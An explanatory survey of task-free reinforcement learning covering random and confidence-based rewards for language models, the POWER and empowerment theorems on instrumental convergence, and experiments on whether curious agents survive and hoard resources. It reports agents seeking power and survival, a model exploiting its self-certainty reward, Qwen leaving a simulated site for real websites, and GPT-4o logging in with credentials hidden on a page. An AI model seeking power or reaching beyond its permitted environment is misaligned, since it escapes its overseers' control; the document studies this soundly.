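Some of the gain may come from how the researchers measured the starting score. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was extremely sensitive to its instructions. Without any training, it scored 49.4% on MATH-500 with its official instructions and 68.8% with a passage of meaningless Latin placeholder text. Training with random rewards brought it to 70.8%, only two points above the placeholder score, and training with correct rewards brought it to 78.5%. The comparison is a little unfair because the researchers picked out this passage and not all irrelevant text helped. Still, the 19-point gain from meaningless text shows that the first measurement understated the model's abilities.

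Wu and colleagues make a similar point about the chat template, the standard markup around a question and answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much better without the template than with it, and much of its apparent gain from training only brought it up to the level it could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before claiming training improved reasoning, researchers should at least show that the trained model outperforms the original model given better prompts or a few worked examples, which require no further training. By this standard, the gain from random rewards was much smaller than 21.4 points.

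The choice of optimiser may also make random rewards look useful. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues compared several training algorithms on random rewards. With RLOO and REBEL, random rewards left performance flat, and only correct rewards improved it. With PPO and GRPO, random rewards could raise or lower performance considerably. Researchers who tried only GRPO and stopped after a few lucky runs could easily mistake this instability for a benefit.

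Oertell and colleagues also tested a bandit problem, in which the learner repeatedly chooses between a few options and nothing else changes. GRPO drifted towards the options that were already more likely, while REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm without clipping, did not. Shao and colleagues' clipping explanation predicts drift in this direction, and here it occurred with no pretraining and nothing to remember. The result doesn't show that the drift is strong enough to explain a 21-point gain in a language model.

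Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of unreliable rewards and consider the explanation for the gains unresolved, partly because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models. The proposed explanations are compatible. A model could have memorised solutions in code, fail to use them under its default instructions, and then use them more often after training because GRPO favours likely text. Memorisation seems to be an important part of the gains on MATH-500, but clipping's role is much less settled. To separate the two effects, researchers would need many runs with and without clipping, the same number of updates in each, the best available prompt for the original model, and new problems of similar difficulty.

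The research covers a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a language model, 44 used Qwen, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Lambert warns that academic experiments use far less computing power for reinforcement learning than the leading companies do. Correct rewards may still teach a model new abilities in longer training, even though random rewards can bring out existing ones in a small model.

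### Rewarding confidence

Other methods also train language models without an answer key, but their rewards depend on the model's output. One method rewards the answer that the model gives most often. Others reward low entropy, or "self-certainty", a measure of how confident the model is as it writes. Changing the answer key would not change these rewards, so they are task-free in the same sense as a coin flip. Unlike a coin flip, they systematically favour some answers over others, which can help if the answers that the model gives most often or most confidently tend to be correct.

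Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each of ten questions and gives the more likely one 60% of the time. The more likely answer is correct on seven questions and wrong on three, so the model's average accuracy is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 54%. If training makes it always give the answer that was more likely, accuracy rises to 70%, although the model has learned no new mathematics. It also never gives the correct answer to the other three questions, which it used to do 40% of the time. If the more likely answer had been wrong on seven questions instead, the same training would have lowered accuracy from 46% to 30%.

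Majority voting can also give mostly correct rewards even when its chosen answers are mostly wrong. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start, but 92% of the rewards were. Wrong answers often differ from one another, so when the most common answer is wrong, most of the other wrong answers don't match it and correctly receive a reward of 0.

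Such training has produced large gains on small sets of questions. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B practised on the 2024 AIME questions without seeing the answers, and its score rose from 12.9% to 40.2%. But that is one of the tests on which Wu and colleagues found signs of memorisation, so it is a poor measure of new reasoning ability.

The gains don't last on larger training sets. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that performance improves at first and then collapses, as training increases the model's confidence in its existing answers. Every reward of this kind in the study eventually failed, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run with majority voting, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

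Average accuracy can also hide the damage. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, majority voting made models lose the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and learn to solve only 0.7% new ones, averaged across three models, although their accuracy on a single attempt stayed flat or rose. Similarly, in the ten-question example, average accuracy rises while the model gets worse on the questions where its most frequent answer is wrong.

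Updating the measure of confidence along with the model doesn't reliably prevent collapse. In one experiment, a model learned to exploit a fixed measure of self-certainty after about 100 steps, while an updated measure remained stable for all 150 steps. In longer experiments by other teams, self-certainty also collapsed.

A small amount of outside checking helps much more. One method accepts the majority answer only after a computer has checked a formal proof of it. Averaged over nine tests, this method did about as well as training with the correct answers (35.40 against 35.56 in one comparison). In another experiment, providing correct answers to 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose at random.

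## States that are useful for most goals

A language model trained on coin flips can draw on little besides its pretraining. An agent in a maze or a game may also benefit from states that are worth reaching whatever its task turns out to be. A state has instrumental value for a goal if reaching it makes the goal easier to achieve. An environment has instrumental structure if some of its states have this value under most reward functions. In such an environment, an agent could learn to reach these states before it knows its task.

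### A fork with four endings

Suppose an agent starts at a fork. Going left takes it to an ending, a state it can never leave. Going right takes it to a hub, where it must pick one of three other endings. Each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and the agent collects the reward of its current state at every step.

A very patient agent's return depends almost entirely on which ending it reaches, since it will stay there forever. Each of the four endings is equally likely to be the best, and going right leads to a hub that can reach three of them, so that choice is optimal in 3/4 of reward draws. The left ending is worth 1/2 per step on average, while the hub is worth 3/4, the average of the largest of its three endings' random rewards.

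A lower discount factor γ reduces the advantage of going right, because the agent has to spend a step in the hub, whose own reward is only average. Going right is optimal with probability 1/2 + γ/4, which is 0.725 at γ = 0.9 and 0.5 at γ = 0.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure this kind of advantage with a quantity they call POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

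Here R is a reward function, V*(s) is the value of state s under the best policy for R, and E averages over a chosen distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over its current state. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns a discounted sum into an average per step, which keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the fork, POWER is 1/2 at the left ending and 3/4 at the hub for any discount factor.

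### When more options win

The patient agent's 3/4 doesn't depend on the uniform distribution. If we shuffle any four different numbers among the endings, the largest lands on the left in a quarter of the orderings. Turner and colleagues use this kind of shuffling to define "most". An action is optimal for most reward functions if, whatever rewards we start with, at least as many ways of shuffling them among the states favour that action as favour the alternative.

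They prove that this holds at every discount factor under two main conditions. First, the paths available after the favoured action must include a copy of the paths available after the other one, with the same pattern of visits once some pairs of states are swapped. Second, the agent must be unable to reach the states on either side without taking the corresponding action at this point. The proof pairs up reward functions. If a reward function favours the side with fewer options, swapping the states gives a different reward function that favours the side with more, so at least as many reward functions favour the larger side as the smaller one.

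The fork fails the condition about copies because the right-hand route has an extra step. If the left-hand route also had an intermediate state, we could swap that state with the hub and the left ending with one of the right-hand endings, and the theorem would apply. A second theorem by Turner and colleagues does cover the fork. It applies to agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future. Intermediate steps don't affect that average, so the theorem compares only the places where the agent can end up. It requires that these places share no states with any other long-run pattern that could be optimal.

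Both theorems assume a finite environment, an agent that sees its exact state and acts optimally, and rewards that depend only on the state.

A state with higher POWER isn't always the better choice for most rewards, because POWER is an average. In a counterexample from the same paper, one action leads to a state from which the agent can reach three endings, while another leads more directly to two of those three. With independent uniform rewards and a patient agent, the first state has a POWER of 3/4 and the second 2/3. But the second action reaches its two endings sooner, so the first is optimal only when the extra ending is the best of the three, which happens in a third of draws.

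### Counting options with empowerment

Empowerment measures options without using rewards at all. It is a channel capacity, here the most information that the agent's action A can carry about the next state S′:

empowerment(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where I is mutual information and the maximum is over all the ways of choosing actions in state s. When actions have certain results, this is just the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. The left ending has log₂1 = 0 bits and the hub has log₂3 ≈ 1.58 bits, so empowerment and POWER agree that the hub is better.

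Adding options raises empowerment much more than POWER. With 1,000 endings instead of three, the hub's empowerment would rise to about 10 bits, but its POWER would rise only from 0.75 to 0.999, because an agent that already has many independent chances of a good reward gains little from another.

Two states can also have the same empowerment but different POWER. In a simplified version of an example by Turner and colleagues, the agent first visits A or B and then stays forever in X or Y. In one environment, A leads only to X and B only to Y. In the other, A and B each lead to both. The starting state's empowerment is 1 bit in both environments at every horizon, because the agent can be in either of two states after any given number of steps. But if A and Y have the higher rewards, the agent can collect both only in the second environment. With rewards drawn independently and uniformly between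 0 and 1 and γ = 0.5, the starting state's POWER is about 0.62 in the first environment and 0.67 in the second.

Multi-step empowerment also requires choosing a horizon. Turner and colleagues give a case in which the empowerment value alternates depending on whether the number of steps is odd or even. They suggest that measuring information about whole paths rather than final states might fix some of these problems.

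### How much depends on the rewards

A different reward distribution can reverse a ranking by POWER. If all the reward is always in one state, that state has the highest POWER, even if it is a dead end. In the fork, if the right-hand endings have rewards between 0 and 0.5 while the left one still ranges up to 1, the hub's POWER falls to 0.375, below the left ending's 0.5. Correlations between rewards also affect the ranking. If the three right-hand endings instead always have the same reward as one another, choosing between them has no benefit, and the hub's POWER is no higher than the left ending's.

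*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the result also depends on how a modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces a single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent can move freely but can never leave, and where it does only trivial things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Similarly, dividing the left ending of the fork into ten endings would make left optimal in 10/13 (77%) of draws.

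If a sensible agent would value all those endings alike, we can't rely on counting states elsewhere either, unless we have some reason to think their rewards differ. Random reward networks avoid part of this problem because they tend to give similar observations similar rewards, so ten identical-looking endings would count as roughly one. The ranking would then depend on which observations the network's architecture treats as similar.

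Tarsney (2025) proves a more general limit in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, using decision trees that end in one of at least three outcomes. Suppose there are three outcomes, and the agent can either rule out one and face a 50% chance of each of the others, or raise one outcome's probability to 60% and leave the others at 20% each. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 expects 1 from the first option and 0.8 from the second, so it prefers the first. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 expects 0.5 from the first option and 0.6 from the second, so it prefers the second.

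The better option differs between the two cases, even though neither favours any particular outcome in advance. Tarsney concludes that no complete ranking by power can predict the likelier choice for every distribution that treats the outcomes alike. POWER avoids this problem only because it requires choosing a distribution first. Some comparisons do hold for all such distributions. If one position offers every lottery over outcomes that another offers, plus more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. Real choices are rarely like this, because most actions rule out some possibilities.

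### From random goals to faster learning

The theorems above concern agents that already know the best policy, so applying them to learning speed is an inference. An agent trained on many random reward functions, as in RLE, has to learn the routes that those rewards require. In the fork, three-quarters of the rewards require going through the hub. If a new task rewards one of the right-hand endings, the agent already knows most of the route.

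Its value estimates would also contain information about POWER. Averaging the hub's optimal value over 100 random rewards, with the formula's subtraction and scaling, would typically give a result within about 0.02 of 3/4. This average approximates POWER only for the family of rewards used in training, and only if the agent acts almost optimally for each one.

An agent in the middle of training does not act optimally, so Turner and colleagues offer a version of POWER that replaces the best policy with the best one the agent knows. They imagine one branch with two endings that are easy to find and another with three endings, two of which each require one exact action out of 10^(10^10). An optimal agent has more POWER on the second branch, but a real learner will almost certainly never discover the two hidden endings, so it is better off on the first. Training on random rewards would therefore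 favour states whose options the agent has found, which may be quite different from the states with the most options.

Some indirect evidence suggests that random goals can help identify states that are useful for many goals. In Turner (2022), *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, an agent pursues a task but receives a penalty for changing its ability to achieve a set of other goals. In small grid worlds, this penalty made the agent behave cautiously while still doing its task, even when the other goals were randomly generated and held no information about what the designers wanted. An irreversible mistake, such as breaking a machine, can affect many goals at once, so the penalty can discourage it even when the goals are random. These results are about caution and don't show that random goals speed up learning.

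### Hubs or coverage?

Perhaps the agent doesn't need hubs, and simply benefits from having been everywhere. The fork lets us compare the two explanations. Suppose a new task rewards one of the four endings, chosen at random. In each episode, the agent goes right with a fixed probability and then chooses evenly among the three endings there. This is how many episodes it needs on average to find the reward:

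| How often the agent goes right | Reward on the left | Reward on the right | Average over all four endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Three-quarters of the time | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Always | Never finds it | 3 | No finite average |

An untrained agent would go right half the time. An agent that only maximised POWER would always go right and never find a reward on the left. The search is fastest on average when the agent goes right three-quarters of the time, which visits every ending equally often. A patient agent that drew a new random reward each episode and followed the best policy for it would also go right three-quarters of the time. So a preference for the hub helps until it makes coverage even, and any stronger preference slows the search down.

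A hub has a different advantage if the agent can wait there. Catenacci Volpi and Polani point out in *Goal-Directed Empowerment* that a highly empowered state is a good place to be before the goal is revealed. Suppose an agent in a 3 × 3 grid can move one square or stay put, and will later learn which square is the goal. On average, the goal is 1.33 moves from the centre and 2 moves from a corner. With a reward of 1 for every step in the goal square and γ = 0.9, POWER is 0.96 in the centre and 0.89 in the corner.

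For patient agents, this advantage almost disappears. At γ = 0.99, the difference between the centre and the corner is less than 0.01. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. An agent in the worse state loses little because it can move to the better one. For patient agents, large differences arise only when moves are hard to undo, like the choice at the fork.

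For extremely impatient agents, only the next step matters. With independent uniform rewards, POWER in a maze is then about 2/3 at a dead end, where the agent can only stay or go back, 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 at a three-way junction. Researchers who mapped POWER in grid mazes found this pattern at a discount factor of 0.01. At 0.99, the highest values were in a few squares near the centre, although by the bound above, neighbouring squares differed by at most 0.01.

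### Places to pass through

A doorway can be necessary for many routes without being a good place to wait. Consider two rooms of five squares each, joined by a single doorway. Of the 45 possible pairs of room squares, 25 have one square in each room, so 56% of trips between two random squares go through the doorway. Yet an agent standing in the doorway can only go forward, go back or stay, which gives it 1.58 bits of one-step empowerment. On an open floor, where it could move in four directions or stay, it would have 2.32 bits.

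Catenacci Volpi and Polani show how keeping empowerment high can conflict with reaching a goal. Their agent plans its moves using a weight that balances the two. In one grid, the shortest way to the goal went through a narrow tunnel. With a weight of 0.03 on the goal, the agent stopped at the entrance. At 0.04 it stopped one square further in, and at 0.17 it went all the way to the goal. The agent had a full model of the grid and did no learning, but the same conflict could affect an agent that trains on empowerment before it gets a task.

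Earlier research on subgoals concentrated on bottlenecks like the doorway. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Automatic Discovery of Subgoals*, looked for states that successful paths have in common and trained the agent to reach them. In grid worlds, this sped up learning on the current task, and the agent could apply what it had learned to related tasks. But the method uses the task reward to identify successful paths, so the results support only part of the case for task-free training, that bottlenecks can be useful once an agent has found them.

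Şimşek and Barto (2008), in *Skill characterization based on betweenness*, define such states from the environment's graph, without needing successful paths. Betweenness measures how many of the shortest paths between other states run through a given state, so it is high for a doorway. Van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Grounding subgoals in information transitions*, consider many goals in an environment with fixed dynamics and measure how much information about its current goal an agent needs in each state. If the four endings of the fork are equally likely goals, the agent needs about 0.81 bits at the start, to decide between left and right, and 1.58 bits at the hub, to choose among the three right-hand goals. The route to the hub is the same for all three, so the agent can practise it without knowing which of them it will get.

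This shared part of the route makes the inference about learning speed plausible. *When Do Skills Help Reinforcement Learning?* studies fixed skills in deterministic environments with sparse rewards, and finds that they help less when the solutions are harder to compress. Routes that share a long section should be easier to compress than routes with nothing in common. The paper also suggests that skills help exploration more than they help an agent learn from experience it already has, and reports that very simple skills, such as fixed sequences of actions, can make learning worse.

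### Pretraining on empowerment

The most direct evidence comes from Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*. They calculated the empowerment of every square in a grid world and trained agents to maximise it. Each agent then had to learn to reach a goal square by further training the same policy. The mutual-information methods discussed earlier instead produce a set of separate skills, which an agent has to choose among when it gets a task.

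One-step empowerment only reflects the walls next to the agent. At 32 steps, the agent could reach most of the grid from almost anywhere, so nearly every square had the same value. Schneider and colleagues therefore added up the values for all horizons, with less weight on longer ones:

E₁ + λE₂ + λ²E₃ + …,

where Eₙ is the empowerment over n steps. They used λ = 0.95 throughout and report that the exact choice made little difference. This worked better than picking a single horizon, where both very short and very long ones reduced the benefit.

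For the simpler algorithms, the team tested every possible goal square, with 835 training runs per algorithm. This rules out the possibility that pretraining helped because a designer had put the goals where an empowered agent would go anyway. Pretraining clearly sped up REINFORCE, a basic method that adjusts the policy directly from the returns of whole episodes. It also helped REINFORCE with a baseline, which makes those returns less noisy. The gain was smaller for an actor-critic method, which learns a value function alongside the policy.

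There was no clear improvement with PPO, which matters because the earlier experiments mainly used PPO to test both RND and RLE. For DQN, the paper reports faster learning and better final results in its text, but a figure caption describes the differences as comparatively minor. The team suspects that pretraining mostly makes learning less noisy, which would help less with algorithms that already reduce noise, but they didn't test this explanation separately. The PPO and DQN agents also learned from images with randomly changing goals, so the algorithm wasn't the only difference.

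Schneider and colleagues came close to testing hubs against coverage. They pretrained some REINFORCE agents to seek out highly empowered squares and gave others the policy used to calculate empowerment, which they describe as visiting each state equally often. Both kinds learned new goals faster than agents without pretraining, and those that sought empowered squares learned fastest. A preference for hubs therefore seems to have added to the benefit of coverage.

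This is the opposite of the result for the fork, but an agent in an ordinary grid can go back the way it came. Seeking the centre doesn't cut it off from any goal, and the centre is closer to most of them. We would need the same comparison in environments with irreversible choices to know whether hubs help more generally. The comparison is also only a rough stand-in for the methods in earlier sections, because a policy calculated to spread an agent's visits may differ from one the agent learns by exploring.

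The program in this experiment also used complete knowledge of the grid's dynamics to calculate where the empowered squares were, so the agents didn't have to discover them. Anyone with that knowledge could simply have planned a route to each goal. The results show that empowerment can give a policy a better starting point, but an agent in an unfamiliar environment might not save experience overall, because it would first have to explore enough to estimate its empowerment.

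## Whether task-free objectives lead agents to survive and gather resources

Moving to the centre of an empty grid is a modest way to keep options open. In a richer environment, an agent can also avoid dying, store food or hold on to a key, and any of these might help with whatever task comes next. The idea that task-free training leads to such behaviour could mean three different things:

- The objective rewards control itself, as empowerment does.
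- The objective rewards something else, such as novelty or a random goal, and the agent has to stay alive and gather resources to get it.
- The agent goes on seeking survival and resources after the designers remove the objective.

An agent might hoard keys while it earns an empowerment reward, then spend them all once the reward stops, so claims about its behavior during and after the reward need separate evidence.

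### Rewarding control directly

A dead agent has only one possible future, so its empowerment is zero. A resource raises empowerment if it lets the agent's actions lead to more distinguishable states. An agent trained to maximise empowerment should therefore learn to stay alive and gather such resources, if it can estimate these effects.

The first level of Montezuma's Revenge shows how strong the incentive could be. It has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and opening a door uses up the key. Suppose we ignore the rest of the game and count only the sets of doors that the agent could eventually open with the keys it holds:

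| Keys held | Possible sets of open doors | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 2.81 |
| 2 | 22 | 4.46 |
| 3 | 42 | 5.39 |
| 4 | 57 | 5.83 |

If an agent with two keys and six locked doors opens one, it has one key and five locked doors left, and its options fall from 4.46 bits to about 2.6. The agent does better by keeping both keys unless the room behind the door adds enough new options.

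Whether maximizing empowerment leads an agent to survive depends on how the designer treats death. Most games start again after the player dies, and a restart restores all the keys. If the empowerment calculation continues into the next game, an agent that has run out of keys can raise its empowerment by dying. The designer can end the calculation at death, but then the agent's aversion to death comes partly from the designer's choice.

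Resources also increase an agent's empowerment only if it is measured over enough future steps. If the nearest door is ten steps away, a key does not change which doors the agent can open within five steps. A longer horizon would capture the key's value, but empowerment is hard to estimate over long horizons. Keller and colleagues suspect that poor estimates of mutual information from images partly explain why many objectives based on control or distinguishable skills did no better than random exploration in Craftax.

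### Staying alive to see something new

A novelty bonus contains no term for survival, but it can still lead an agent to avoid death if the agent values future bonuses, death sends it back to familiar places, and staying alive takes it to less familiar ones. Suppose an agent earns a bonus of 0.1 per step in a new room, and dying would send it back to the start, where it would earn 0.01 per step for the 50 steps it needs to return. Without discounting, the agent would lose 50 × (0.1 − 0.01) = 4.5 in bonuses by dying.

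In Burda and colleagues' curiosity study, agents tended to avoid dying although nothing told them that a game had ended. They write that death is "to be avoided only if it is boring". In their RND paper, they compare the agent to a person trying a tricky move to reach a suspected secret room, for whom the real penalty for failing is having to replay the dull part of the game.

The condition about familiar places often doesn't hold. Early in training, the opening is new too. Later, the new room may become as familiar as the opening, and then the agent in the example loses nothing by dying. In a game that draws a new map for every episode, dying even gives the agent new places to explore. An agent has something to lose only while it keeps finding new rooms.

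RND agents also gather resources, in a loose sense. In Montezuma's Revenge, even agents that Burda and colleagues trained on the bonus alone picked up keys, apparently because keys open new rooms. But picking up an object is also a rare event. In one episode that the team plotted, the bonus spiked when the agent picked up objects, and especially when it handled a torch. An agent could therefore take a key because taking it is novel, without having learned anything about doors. Adding keys that open nothing would help distinguish the two explanations.

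The agents are also bad at saving keys. The level has six doors but only four keys, and the player must open the last two doors to finish, so two easier doors have to stay shut. RND agents rarely left them shut, because the benefit of saving a key was too small and too distant to outweigh the immediate reward for using it. These agents also received the game's points, which encouraged them to open the nearer doors, so the novelty reward was not the only cause.

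A key can have instrumental value even if the agent spends it. Turner notes in the post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* that consumers gain money in order to spend it, and that agents usually end up using their power too. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents fail because they spend their keys on the wrong doors.

### Why novelty can favour danger

Once RND agents had collected all the rewards they could reliably get, they often began playing with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour in Pitfall!.

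Dangerous states may be hard to reach and therefore remain rare in the agent's experience. An agent can stand in a safe corridor for thousands of steps, but a jump over a skull lasts a moment and may end in death. With a count bonus of 1/√n, the agent earns 0.01 per step in a corridor it has visited 10,000 times and 0.1 in a jump it has visited 100 times.

With these numbers, the agent can receive a larger total bonus by jumping, even if the jump always kills it. Suppose it then takes eight steps through familiar places to get back to the skull. Over those nine steps it receives 0.1 + 8 × 0.01 = 0.18, twice the 0.09 it would receive in the corridor. This assumes that the agent's bonus return continues into the next game, as it did in the main RND experiments.

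Jumping over a skull again and again takes skill at not dying, so this behavior isn't evidence that RND agents are indifferent to survival. It does count against the idea that they generally prefer safe places.

A theorem in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) describes a more extreme version of the problem. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually performs as well as possible in any environment. To do this, it must try everything infinitely often, so every conceivable event eventually either happens or becomes inaccessible. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated. The proof assumes that the agent can't count on near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that could would be able to stop exploring safely.

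For example, an agent that takes a 1% risk of destruction 300 times has about a 5% chance of surviving. But the theorem concerns exploration that never ends, so it doesn't predict how an agent with a fading bonus will behave in a run of limited length.

### What curious agents gather in survival games

In many environments, an agent can stay alive by doing nothing. *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced the game Crafter partly to remove this shortcut. The player must find food and water, sleep somewhere safe and fight off zombies. It can also gather wood, stone, coal and iron to make tools. The game tracks 22 achievements, such as collecting coal or making a stone sword.

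Agents played for a million steps, some of them without any task reward. Plan2Explore, one of these, seeks out experiences that its world model can't yet predict confidently:

| Player | Score | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 50.5% | 14.3 |
| DreamerV2, with task reward | 10.0% | 9.0 |
| Plan2Explore, without task reward | 2.1% | 2.1 |
| RND, without task reward | 2.0% | 0.7 |
| Random play | 1.6% | 2.1 |

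The score is a kind of geometric mean of the success rates, so raising one rate from 0% to 1% increases the score as much as raising another from 49% to 99%. The curious agents scored only slightly above random play. Even PPO, which trained on the task reward and scored 4.6%, rarely collected coal or built stone tools.

But RND's returns were lower than random play's. Each achievement is worth 1 the first time it happens in an episode, and losing all nine health points subtracts 0.9. If every episode ended in death, random play therefore unlocked about three achievements per life and RND about 1.6. The returns varied a lot, so RND may not be worse than random play, but it didn't learn to live well. It also had only a million steps, compared with nearly two billion frames in Montezuma's Revenge. Crafter also draws a new map for each life, so dying doesn't send the agent back to places it has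 already seen.

A result from Minecraft is more favourable. Matusch and colleagues tested five agents on a task that rewards collecting wood. The RND agent, trained without that reward, earned more of it than any of the other four, including a PPO agent trained to collect wood. It's hard to tell whether the RND agent was gathering resources in any useful sense, because chopping a tree changes what the agent sees, which could earn a novelty bonus even if the wood were worthless.

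Lidayan and colleagues measured empowerment more directly in their modified version of Crafter. They trained one agent with NovelD, which gives a large reward for crossing from familiar into novel territory and uses RND to distinguish the two. This agent's empowerment was comparable to that of an agent rewarded for achievements and health, and higher than that of the children who played. An agent trained to maximise entropy had lower empowerment than either of the other trained agents, so the result depends on which task-free objective is used.

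To calculate this measure, the researchers added up the one-step empowerment of every situation in a player's history, giving little credit for actions the player hadn't tried. A high total therefore means that the player has learned to control many situations, but it doesn't show that the player was carrying more supplies or had more options left at the end.

*Motif* (2023) found stronger survival behaviour in the dungeon game NetHack, but its reward came from a language model's preferences between game events. An agent trained on the game's own reward rushed down into the dungeon, while one trained only on the language model's reward killed more monsters, gained more experience levels and lived longer. An agent trained on both rewards scored higher but died sooner. The language model had presumably learned from human writing that staying alive matters, so this result isn't evidence about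 rewards that lack such knowledge.

### From useful to pursued

The theorems about instrumental value show that keeping options open is part of the best policy for most reward functions, at least in environments with the right structure. An agent that trains on many random reward functions learns good policies for them, so it should learn to stay alive and, if resources add options, to gather them.

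Tarsney gives a more general argument about survival. A destroyed agent can bring about only one probability distribution over outcomes. A surviving agent could usually get the same distribution by doing nothing, and it can choose others as well, so an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose survival. Tarsney acknowledges that this is somewhat idealised. For example, other agents might react to a surviving agent's presence, and doing nothing would then not have the same result as being destroyed.

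All-purpose resources could have a stronger effect. If a resource improves an agent's chances whatever its goal, an agent that prefers some outcomes to others will accept some risk to get it. Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, the best worth 1 and the worst worth 0, and the agent has a 50% chance of the best outcome without the resource and 80% with it. If trying to get the resource brings the worst outcome with probability p, the attempt is worthwhile when (1 − p) × 0.8 > 0.5, so the agent will accept any risk below 37.5%.

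But real choices usually close off some options while opening others. Tarsney's proof, described earlier, shows that such choices can't always be ranked by power, which limits what we can predict. The exception is an agent that could bring about almost any outcome almost at will, which is far more power than a simulated agent choosing between a key and a skull has. An agent with nearly any goal would prefer that position to most alternatives, unless getting there meant giving up a lot or the agent already expected to do very well.

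Thorstad objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't necessarily rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Thorstad also points out that Turner and colleagues prove results about preserving options, but only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. These objections are to the claim that advanced AI would seek enough power to disempower humanity, which is far stronger than any claim about agents gathering keys or food.

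Another objection is that a result about "most reward functions" may not predict how a particular agent will behave. The theorems are about shuffling rewards among states, but an agent acts on the values it has. A person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Shuffling could reverse those values, and many more crimes could be added to the list, but this doesn't make the person likely to commit one unless the process that shaped their values could easily have produced the shuffled version.

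This objection is weaker against training on random rewards, because the program draws the agent's goals at random. An agent trained with RLE pursues one arbitrary reward after another, so the share of rewards that favour survival affects what it practises. Once the random rewards stop, the objection applies again, because the agent has only one task. Whether resources help with most other goals then matters only if practice has left the agent with a habit of gathering them.

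In a note added to the post in May 2023, Turner also called the original theorem correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorem describes the policies that would be optimal for a given reward, but training uses rewards to adjust a network, which may end up far from optimal or pursue something other than the reward.

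Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption of optimality. They consider any procedure whose choice depends on a parameter, such as a reward function. The procedure is retargetable from A to B if a suitable change to the parameter switches its choice from A to B. For example, a procedure that chooses A when the parameter is 1 and B when it is 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 chooses B in five of the six cases, although it isn't optimising anything. A procedure that always chooses A is not retargetable. When a procedure is retargetable towards a larger set of outcomes, most parameter settings lead it into that set. Since a dead agent has few outcomes left, this tends to favour staying alive.

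Turner's thesis applies this reasoning to policies that agents might learn in Montezuma's Revenge. RLE's results suggest that the condition should be checked in each case. Random rewards led the agent into every room of the four-room grid, but its very low score in Montezuma's Revenge suggests that they seldom led it far in that game. A reward for being in a distant room can't retarget an agent that never reaches the room during training. Such an agent behaves much like the stubborn procedure when it comes to leaving the first few rooms.

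### Estimating control in language model agents

Testing any of these claims requires a way to measure how much control an agent has. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed one for agents that read and act through text. It measures effective empowerment, which is the average of

log [P(s′ | s, a) / P(s′ | s)],

where s is the current state, a is the agent's action and s′ is a state a random number of steps later. If an agent goes left half the time and right half the time, and these always lead to different final states, the result is 1 bit. If it always goes left, the result is 0, even though it could have gone right. The measure therefore reflects the options an agent uses across its runs, while ordinary empowerment reflects the options it has.

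Counting states doesn't work well with text, because many sentences can describe the same situation. The method converts text into lists of numbers and trains networks to pick out the real future observation from a set that includes observations from other runs. The networks do this once using only the current observation and once using both the observation and the action. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the action affected the future. In small grid worlds and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the researchers could calculate the true values, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values.

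The researchers then applied the method to WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, using GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. In three of the four types of site, the rank correlation between empowerment and task reward was between 0.83 and 0.94. Across all sites combined it was only 0.39, though simple measures of variety in the agents' behaviour had correlations of 0.16 or less.

The failures show that an agent's control over its environment can differ from its competence at a task. On the shopping site, there was no clear relationship between empowerment and task performance, perhaps because the tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching pages. In 40% of its runs on the Reddit tasks, Qwen left the simulated site for real websites, which raised its empowerment without helping with the task. In a customer-service benchmark, smaller models invented invalid tool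 calls when handling retail requests, and the varied error messages made them look more empowered than the largest model.

Song and colleagues also looked for moments when an agent gains access to more of its environment. They removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site and put the username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o with a short memory logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Its estimated empowerment rose sharply when it typed valid credentials, averaging 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 bits for invalid ones. (True empowerment can't be negative, but the approximation can.) The difference was clear for passwords but not for usernames, which makes sense, since a username alone doesn't give access.

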